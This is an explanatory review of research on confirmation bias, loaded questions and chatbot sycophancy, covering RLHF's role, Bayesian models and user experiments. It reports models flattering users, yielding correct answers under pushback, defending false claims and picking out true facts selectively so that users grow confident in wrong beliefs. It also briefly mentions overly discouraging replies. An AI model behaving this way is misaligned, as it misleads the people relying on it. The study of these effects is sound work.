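# Confirmation bias and over-reliance on AI-generated text: how users come to accept misinformation and plagiarise by accident

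## How the wording of a question steers the answer towards the user's belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It can begin before a person sees any evidence. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them tends to look up "caffeine health risks", which already contains the hypothesis, rather than the more open "caffeine health effects". Long before search engines existed, psychologists found in the laboratory that people with a hunch tend to ask questions that will get a yes if the hunch is right, even when they have no wish to be flattered. The rule-discovery experiment in the next section involves the same habit.

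A leading question can skew the response of a system built to answer questions as asked. Stafford's *Confirmation bias in search* describes how this happens in search engines. Pages that contain the phrase "health benefits" overlap more with a search for the health benefits of coriander than pages that lack it, so they rank higher. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce text of their own, and the prompt's effect on their answers is less visible. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, treat the probability of an answer as a weighted average over the ways a model might interpret the prompt. If x is the prompt, z the answer, and θ one interpretation, including which premises the model treats as true, then P(z | x) = ∫ P(z | x, θ) P(θ | x) dθ. Rewording the question shifts the weights, P(θ | x), so a phrase like "proven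 risks" favours interpretations in which the risks are real. Kim and Torr offer this as a way of thinking about models, and nobody could inspect a model and list its θs.

Their example is MSG, a flavour enhancer that is safe according to the scientific consensus. The three wordings of the question below are adapted from theirs, each with the sort of evidence that would fit it.

| Wording | What it takes for granted | Evidence that fits |
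|---|---|---|
| Which health risks has science proved that MSG causes? | MSG is harmful | Reports of headaches after meals; studies at very high doses |
| Which studies show that the MSG scare is a misconception? | MSG is harmless | Controlled trials that found no consistent effect; regulators' approvals |
| What does the evidence say about MSG in small doses? | Neither | Both of the above, with the doses and the quality of the studies |

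The first two wordings are equally one-sided, but the second leads to the right conclusion. A loaded question therefore does little harm when the user's belief is correct, but when the belief is wrong, the answer leaves out information that might have corrected it. The user can't tell from the answer which case applies. When Kim and Torr reworded questions this way across several models, factual accuracy rose or fell depending on the slant.

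### The narrow search effect

The fullest evidence on the human side comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Leung and Urminsky preregistered 14 of the studies, filing their plans before collecting the data.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, from caffeine to bitcoin, and then wrote a search query for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way the queries leaned. Most had no slant, and the share that did ranged from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic effects of coronavirus. On every topic, the direction of the slant correlated weakly with the writer's prior belief (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure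 about. Only 8% of this second group said they had worded the query to confirm what they thought, and excluding them barely changed the result, which suggests that most people did not slant their queries on purpose.

Leung and Urminsky tested how a slanted query affects belief. They had 1,658 people search Google for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", assigning the wording at random so that prior beliefs would be about the same in both groups. On all six topics, beliefs after the search differed in the direction of the phrase. For caffeine, on a seven-point scale where higher means healthier, the average was 5.06 after a search for benefits, 3.51 after a search for risks and 4.43 after a search for both. In a follow-up test, they gave 251 people the same page of results under different search terms and found no difference, which rules out the phrase alone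 as the cause.

In one study, 774 people each read an answer from ChatGPT-3.5 to one of two opposed queries. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, and they also differed on caffeine. The groups diverged even though the answers included points from the other side. For example, the answer on caffeine's benefits also mentioned insomnia, restlessness and a fast heartbeat. A further study found the effect for caffeine with Microsoft's Bing running on GPT-4, although Bing sometimes broadened a query, turning "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and cons. Both tools are several generations old, and participants in the ChatGPT study read a ready-made answer and could not ask a follow-up, so the size of the effect with a current chatbot is unknown.

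Slanted search results can also change what people do. In a Dutch laboratory study, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These effects come from wordings that the researchers chose because they were opposed. The effect is much smaller when people choose their own words, as another of the studies shows. In that study, 751 people stated their belief about caffeine and wrote a query. Half then searched with their own query, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own query, each point of prior belief predicted 0.64 of a point of belief afterwards. Only 0.045 of that, about 7%, came from prior belief slanting the query. With the balanced query, the figure was 0.55 instead of 0.64, a reliable but modest difference.

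Leung and Urminsky also tested broadening the answer while leaving the question unchanged. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects thinking ability. One version of the chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who used the broad version had more positive beliefs about ageing (3.98 against 3.40), and the two versions were rated equally useful and relevant. A custom search engine that mixed in opposing results without telling users produced a similar shift. However, the outcome measured was the group's average belief, which can shift without getting any closer to the truth. Leung and Urminsky also expect smaller shifts on topics where people hold strong views.

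### Chatting compared with searching

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked whether chatbots encourage selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's views, even more than search engines do. Their 115 participants researched a contested American policy issue (universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt) before writing a short essay. Forty used a conventional search page, and the rest used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

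The main measure was the share of a person's queries that fitted their existing attitude minus the share that went against it. This was 1.5% with the search page, 15% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so the gap between the search page and the chatbots is roughly half a query per person. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write longer and more opinionated messages when the exchange feels like a conversation. Some of the queries support this, such as one participant's opening message, which called American college disgustingly overpriced.

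The comparison probably understates the bias in web search, though, because people who search also choose what to click, and the main measure could not capture that choice. Search users opened an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. Attitudes did not shift more in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three. But when participants later rated their agreement with two new articles, chatbot users favoured the one that supported their view over the one that opposed it by 1.8 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for search users.

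In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people, assigned each a chatbot that leaned towards or against their own view, and compared them with the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment.

| | Chatbot agreed with user | Neutral | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards own view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Lean of essay towards own view | 52% | 35% | 16% |
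| Shift in attitude towards own view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

With an agreeable chatbot, queries became almost three times as one-sided. The opposing chatbot hardly changed how people asked, although it did make their essays more balanced. Some of these differences are uncertain. The attitude shift, for example, just missed the usual threshold for significance when compared with the neutral version (p = 0.053). The most telling detail may be that, in a routine check on whether users could see the slant, they noticed it when the chatbot opposed them but rated the agreeable chatbot about as biased as the neutral one.

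This early result comes from small samples and a mid-2023 model, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since. The closest related study is *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), a non-political experiment on finding live events in a catalogue. People who could only chat tended to see just the part of the catalogue they already had in mind, and they searched for longer with worse results. Those who had chat alongside ordinary filters did about as well as those with filters alone. This suggests that chat can narrow a search even without opinionated conversation, because filters show users the available options, while an empty chat box leaves them to think of the categories themselves.

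*No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations* (Bruns, 2025) reports contrary evidence from a conference talk by the researcher Victoria Vziatysheva, who found no evidence of selective exposure in how people word search engine queries. This is consistent with the near-zero figure for Sharma and colleagues' search group. It is harder to reconcile with Leung and Urminsky's findings, unless correlations as weak as theirs show up only in large samples.

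### Stating a belief and asking for support

A prompt can carry a user's belief in more than one way, and *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, August 2026) separates two of them. The study used 160 prompts on ten topics, some matters of opinion (abortion, free speech) and some of fact (gravity, the angles of a triangle). Every prompt opened with a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported the belief, or on evidence that challenged it. Six models answered each prompt ten times.

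The design is symmetrical, so a model whose answers were unaffected by the belief or the instruction would score about 50% in both columns below.

| Model | Answer followed the instruction | Answer matched the stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 47% |
| Apertus 70B | 68% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 52% |

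Stating a belief had very little effect on the answers. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the stated belief reliably more than 50% of the time, and the effect was detectable on four of the ten topics, including climate change and LGBT rights. Asking for one-sided evidence shifted every model's answers, even on factual questions. When asked about the angles of a triangle, the models gave the answer the instruction favoured 75% of the time. Assuming they were always right when the instruction favoured the true answer, they must have given the false answer about half the time when the instruction favoured it. Some defended the false answer by citing curved surfaces, where the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees. Letting the models reason more before answering made no difference.

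The test is artificial because it forces a yes or no answer, and few people tell a chatbot outright to take their side. Adas and colleagues place ordinary prompts somewhere between the two conditions. But "caffeine health risks" is quite close to the second condition because it asks for one kind of evidence, even though it states no opinion. That would explain why people who don't want flattery still get one-sided answers.

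### Questions that rest on a false premise

Some questions go further and presuppose something untrue. For example, a patient who finds a small lump and asks how to treat their lymphoma is assuming that the lump is lymphoma. Models used to leave most such assumptions uncorrected. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a set of cancer questions with false presuppositions, no leading model corrected more than 30% of them, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%.

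*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum and that doctors there had declined to answer as asked. Each reply was scored on whether it addressed a false assumption in the question and, separately, on whether it answered the original question anyway. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of cases but still answered as asked in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 78% and 60%. In one case, a diabetic woman with a red, injured toe asked how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned against trying if the toe was getting worse, then explained how to do it. Doctors reviewed ten GPT-5 replies that contained a correction and found that in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. Giving the models a list of the false assumptions in advance helped, but GPT-5 still answered as asked in 60% of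 cases and Claude in 33%.

The rise from 5.8% to 88% overstates the progress, because *Cancer-Myth* used language models to write questions designed to trip up other models. Models have still improved. On a general test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80%, Opus 4.6 76% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 56.7%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of a technical report by the developer, Anthropic.

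Narrow questions are usually fine, however. Leung and Urminsky point out that someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours gains nothing from learning its height, and Kim and Torr accept that a one-sided prompt suits a user who wants one side. Most questions also contain no false premise. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found false premises in about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations. The sample is small, and they expect higher rates in medicine and law, where people know less about what they are asking.

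Wang and colleagues also show that a model that catches most false presuppositions can reject many true ones. Asked to judge presuppositions from the *Cancer-Myth* questions one at a time, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web access made little difference (96 and 36). If those rates held for 100 everyday questions with one presupposition each, 13 of them false, the model would correctly reject about 12 presuppositions and wrongly reject about 58. It did better on simple encyclopaedic facts, accepting 76% of the true presuppositions when it could search the web. Even so, when Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% rate, the best method overall was to answer the question directly, which rarely catches a false premise.

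Better premise-checking would not help with a query like "caffeine health risks", because caffeine does have health risks and there is no false premise to find. Every sentence of the answer can be accurate and the answer can still leave out evidence that points the other way. Users have some sense that phrasing matters. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that many blamed their own wording when an answer fell short. Their strategies conflicted, with some writing as much detail as they could, others keeping it short, and others starting broadly and narrowing down. The strategies the researchers recorded did not include asking for the opposing case.

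## How an agreeable chatbot raises confidence in a wrong belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, so that its answers change with what the user seems to believe. This is separate from the problem of loaded questions, which can get one-sided answers even from a model that isn't sycophantic. A sycophantic model may accept a false statement, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a weak idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out that someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer will probably hear yes, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

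Batista and Griffiths cite two 2025 papers that found high rates of sycophancy. *SycEval* recorded it in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, and in 14.7% of cases a model gave up a correct answer after the user disagreed. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average (46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families). These figures are hard to reconcile with the August 2026 test in the previous section, where a user's stated belief barely changed six models' answers. The results may differ partly because users in that test never pushed back.

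### Why training on human ratings encourages agreement

Developers usually finish a chatbot's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score those answers higher, and the chatbot will give more of them.

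Raters do seem to favour agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers at Anthropic analysed existing rating data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of answer y beating answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores, r:

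P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

In an idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favours high scores. When a user believes something false, the training makes agreement more likely if and only if agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones.

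For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before this training, and raters prefer agreement to correction 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With β = 1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the model agrees 54% of the time after training. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. A model that never agreed before training would still never agree, because its odds of agreement start at zero and multiplying them leaves them at zero.

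Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. So training on ratings can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on the bias in the comparisons, a point that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also stresses. Sycophancy went up in the one model that Shapira and colleagues compared before and after RLHF.

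Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer the agreeing answer. It may feel more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception and think the wrong answer is right. The second reason is ordinary confirmation bias, passed from the raters to the chatbot and then to people who never rated anything. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a user is a riskier training signal than an independent rater's judgement.

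Comparing raters with one another would not reveal a preference they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about biases that come from raters' working conditions, and it applies equally to a shared preference for agreement. Sometimes the result is obvious enough for the developer to act, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

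### How agreement misleads a rational user

Batista and Griffiths show that a sycophantic chatbot can make users more confident in a wrong belief even if they are neither vain nor lazy. They treat sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which the chatbot draws its examples from whatever the user currently thinks instead of from the world, as an impartial source would. The user in their analysis weighs evidence perfectly and has no wish to be right, but does not know how the chatbot chooses its examples.

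For example, suppose a hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers (triples) are allowed, and there are only two candidates. Rule A allows 10 triples. Rule B allows 1,000, including those 10. The true rule is B, but the user considers the two equally likely and tells the chatbot that the rule might be A. The chatbot replies with a triple that fits A.

The user assumes that the triple is a random draw from everything the true rule allows. The chance of drawing that triple is 1 in 10 under A and 1 in 1,000 under B, so by Bayes' rule each triple multiplies the odds in favour of A by 100. After one triple, the user is 99% sure of A, and after three the odds are a million to one. Yet every triple was an example of the true rule, B. If the chatbot had drawn its triples at random from B, 99 in 100 would have refuted A.

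The user's only mistake is the assumption about where the triples come from. A user who knew that the chatbot would pick from A's ten triples whichever rule was true would give this triple the same probability under both rules, and the odds would stay at 50:50.

Across many users, the average belief in A does not move. Suppose 2,000 people start at 50:50, and 1,000 of them tell the chatbot A while the other 1,000 tell it B. Everyone who said A gets a triple that fits A and becomes about 99% sure of it (100/101). Of those who said B, 990 get a triple that A forbids and rule A out. The other 10 get one of the ten triples that fit both rules and also become about 99% sure of A. That leaves 1,010 people with a belief of 100/101 and 990 with a belief of zero, so the average is (1,010 × 100/101) / 2,000 = 0.5.

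All 2,000 people are now certain or nearly certain, and about half of them are wrong. The split would be the same if A were true, because the chatbot's choices depended only on what people had said. With an impartial chatbot and B as the true rule, about 1,980 of the 2,000 would have dropped A after one triple.

Batista and Griffiths prove the general result. Let d₀ be the evidence the user starts with, h* the hypothesis they state, drawn in proportion to their belief, and d₁ the chatbot's example. The expected belief in any hypothesis h after the exchange is

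Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀) ] × [ Σ over h* of p(d₁|h*) p(h*|d₀) ] = p(h|d₀)

The last sum on the left equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave the user's initial belief. The chatbot's examples follow exactly the pattern the user already expects, so on average they cannot shift the user's belief. The same holds in every later round.

### Whether warnings or true facts protect the user

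The derivation assumes an unsuspecting user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether it helps to warn the user, or to stop the chatbot from inventing things. They simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out considering both answers equally likely and states an opinion in each round. With some probability, the chatbot picks the reply that best supports that opinion; otherwise it reports a fact at random. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. They measured the share of 10,000 conversations in which the user at some point became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

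This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered and was free to make things up. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate. Even a chatbot that flattered in only one round out of ten did measurably more harm than an impartial one. In the vaccine example, the chatbot can mention today's report of a severe allergic reaction and leave out today's study that found no link with autism.

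Warned users did better too. They had to work out both the answer and how sycophantic the chatbot was, and they usually discounted one that flattered constantly. Moderate sycophancy was harder to spot, and when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, warned users still went wrong more often than with an impartial one. A chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more than one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

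The simulation uses made-up settings, and its users hear about the question only from the chatbot. A real person who also reads a newspaper or talks to a doctor has evidence that the chatbot did not select. But real people are worse than ideal reasoners at discounting what a flattering chatbot tells them. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

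### The experiment with number triples

Batista and Griffiths's experiment is based on a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He showed people the triple 2-4-6 and told them that it fitted a hidden rule. They then proposed triples of their own, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", tried 8-10-12 and were told that it fitted, but the rule was only that the numbers increase. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt and 21 did so eventually.

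Searches like "caffeine health risks" come from a habit of testing a guess with examples that ought to fit it. This strategy is often sensible, especially when what one is looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because then every test comes back positive.

In the new version, the chatbot supplied the triples, so participants' own choice of tests could not cause the error. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people and had them talk to GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

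| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond running the task | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Give triples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Give triples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give triples from a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

All the triples in the last three groups fit the true rule. A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically but not told which triples to give, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

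Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and fell by 15.8 points when they saw contradicting triples. GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as deliberate confirmation.

The evidence on discovery is more mixed. Random triples clearly beat the default chatbot, by 23.6 percentage points, but the difference between confirming and contradicting triples was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.14). This result does not fit well with the theory that confirmation does harm. The difference may have been small because the contradicting triples were not varied enough. Batista and Griffiths give the example 2-8-14, which refutes "goes up by two" but still goes up in equal steps, so a participant could move to a slightly broader rule that was also wrong.

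Drop-out was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because being wrong three times in a row is discouraging. This difference probably does not explain the gap in discovery. If 16% of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

A larger doubt is that the result may not carry over to beliefs that people care about. The task took about five minutes, and participants had no personal stake in a question about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths note that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift. But they also note that developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on those subjects, which could make the effect stronger.

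### Models that look for confirmation themselves

Batista and Griffiths list several possible reasons why GPT-5.1 confirmed people's guesses without being told to. Training on ratings may have encouraged it. The model may also treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or favour examples that continue the conversation smoothly.

*Failing to Falsify* found similar behaviour with no user to please, which points to another possible explanation. Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models a version of Wason's task in which the model proposes up to 45 triples and learns whether each one fits the hidden rule. They divided the number of proposals that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its ratio was 0.14, or about one contradicting test for every seven confirming ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, had a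 ratio of 0.66. Among Wason's participants, the ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong.

Two techniques developed for human subjects helped. One is to ask the model to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its opposite. The other is to ask for a new triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect. Together they raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. These averages match the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. In the five that answered directly, asking for an opposite triple raised the rate only from 19% to 25%, and asking for two rules lowered it to 13%.

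Models that tested their guesses more critically tended to find the rule more often, but other factors also mattered. Letting the Qwen models reason first improved their success but made their tests more one-sided. Corrective instructions also do not work for every bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that these instructions slightly lowered accuracy on judgement problems such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number skews an estimate.

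The cause of the problem makes little difference to someone who asks a chatbot to help test a hunch, because the chatbot supplies supporting examples either way. It matters more to developers, since a fix aimed only at flattery could leave this behaviour in place.

### Effects on political opinions and personal conflicts

Two sets of experiments come closer to everyday use. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, questioned it, or had no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The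 second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot made them less extreme and less certain. People also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy relative to others after talking to the validating chatbot. They considered it unbiased and the questioning one highly biased, much as users did in the selective-exposure experiment in the previous section.

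The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effect of facts from that of flattery. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others agreed or disagreed without giving any. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. This fits the sampling account well. Even a chatbot that is merely polite can evidently do harm by selecting its facts.

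Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user seeking personal advice had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

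They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
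| Belief in being "in the right" (seven-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (seven-point scale) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures show the difference between people who got an agreeable reply and people who got a critical one. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone did not affect these judgements, and neither did telling people that it came from an AI. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

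There was no neutral group for comparison, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from agreement making them surer. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people the chatbot made more confident may have been right.

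### Whether newer models agree less, and whether users would accept it

Developers report large reductions in sycophancy. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a check of company announcements, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported substantial progress with GPT-5. In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone.

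Wizwand's April 2026 leaderboard, *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, is less encouraging. It lists sycophancy rates of 53% for GPT-5.2 and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, against 34% for the much older GPT-4o. With about 100 test items per model, a gap of 19 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o's lower rate is odd, because OpenAI had to withdraw one of its updates for flattery. The test may measure a different kind of agreement, or it may have used a different version of the model.

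"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and a model can improve on one but not another. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, since an answer can be polite without endorsing a false premise. OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5, but the later GPT-5.1 still gave people examples that fitted their guesses. A test that checks whether a model repeats a user's false statement would miss this, because every example was true.

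Commercial incentives may also limit progress. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred and chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged their beliefs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user, but confirmation bias, in the form of a preference for agreement, makes people more likely to pick one.

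Still, the alternative in these studies was a chatbot that challenged or criticised the user, which anyone might find hard to put up with. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people stopped taking a chatbot seriously because it behaved like a yes-man, while others noticed the flattery and didn't mind. The ratings of Leung and Urminsky's broader chatbot suggest that people may also accept a wider range of evidence more readily than outright disagreement.

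## What makes users believe an answer

Users may accept a chatbot's false answer because it fits what they already thought (confirmation bias). They may also give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, whatever they thought before (automation bias). A long answer, a confident tone or a list of references can add to either effect. Asking a chatbot for the opposing case may help someone with a firm opinion, but it does little for someone who had no opinion and simply believes the machine.

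In everyday use these causes overlap. If someone suspects that coffee is bad for them and gets a long, confident answer that agrees, its length, its confidence and its agreement with their view all give them reason to believe it. Researchers try to separate these causes by recording a person's view first and then controlling whether the AI agrees with it.

### Agreement with the user's own judgement

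Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written patient cases and advice from a mock AI system on diagnosis and triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind). Participants trusted the advice more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement. *‘Just like I thought’* tested automation bias against confirmation bias in street-level bureaucrats (public servants who deal directly with citizens). It also found that they trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

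Trusting advice that matches one's own view can be reasonable. Suppose a clinician and an AI system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. The clinician should therefore be more confident when the system gives the same diagnosis.

Agreement between a clinician and an AI is good evidence only if their errors are unrelated. It is much weaker evidence if the system learned from the same mistaken textbook as the clinician, and no evidence at all if a sycophantic chatbot is repeating the user's own guess. *When two wrongs don't make a right* examined shared mistakes in a web experiment where 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation when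 it mirrored their own flawed estimate, an effect known as false confirmation. Time pressure appeared to weaken the effect, which would be surprising if haste caused the bias.

The most detailed experiment on agreement is about self-diagnosis. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation and chose again. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, in random order.

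| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 4.46 to 5.42 | 4.42 to 4.34 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

People gave up their own diagnosis almost half the time after two or three machine-generated sentences. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain this. Their case for confirmation bias rests mainly on the confidence ratings, which rose by almost a point when the machine agreed but barely fell when it disagreed. They argue that someone who weighed both kinds of evidence equally would lose about as much confidence from a contradiction as they gained from a confirmation.

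That argument has a gap, because the second rating refers to whichever diagnosis the person ended up with. Suppose someone considers their first choice 50% likely and the other two diagnoses 25% each, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, if the AI agrees, they should be 82% sure of their first choice. If it names one of the other two, they should switch and be 61% sure of the new one. Their confidence rises by 32 points after agreement and by 11 after disagreement, even though they treated the AI's advice the same way both times.

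After a contradiction, people in the experiment who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24), while those who kept their diagnosis lost some confidence (−0.36). Röthlingshöfer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the cases in which people kept their first choice, and the gap between agreement and disagreement was just as large. This is better evidence, but the people in the agreement and disagreement cases still differ. Anyone who trusted the AI a great deal would have switched after a contradiction and been excluded, leaving people who trusted it less. The researchers did not separate participants by how much they trusted the AI in general, so the analysis cannot distinguish a general distrust of AI from a particular resistance to contradiction.

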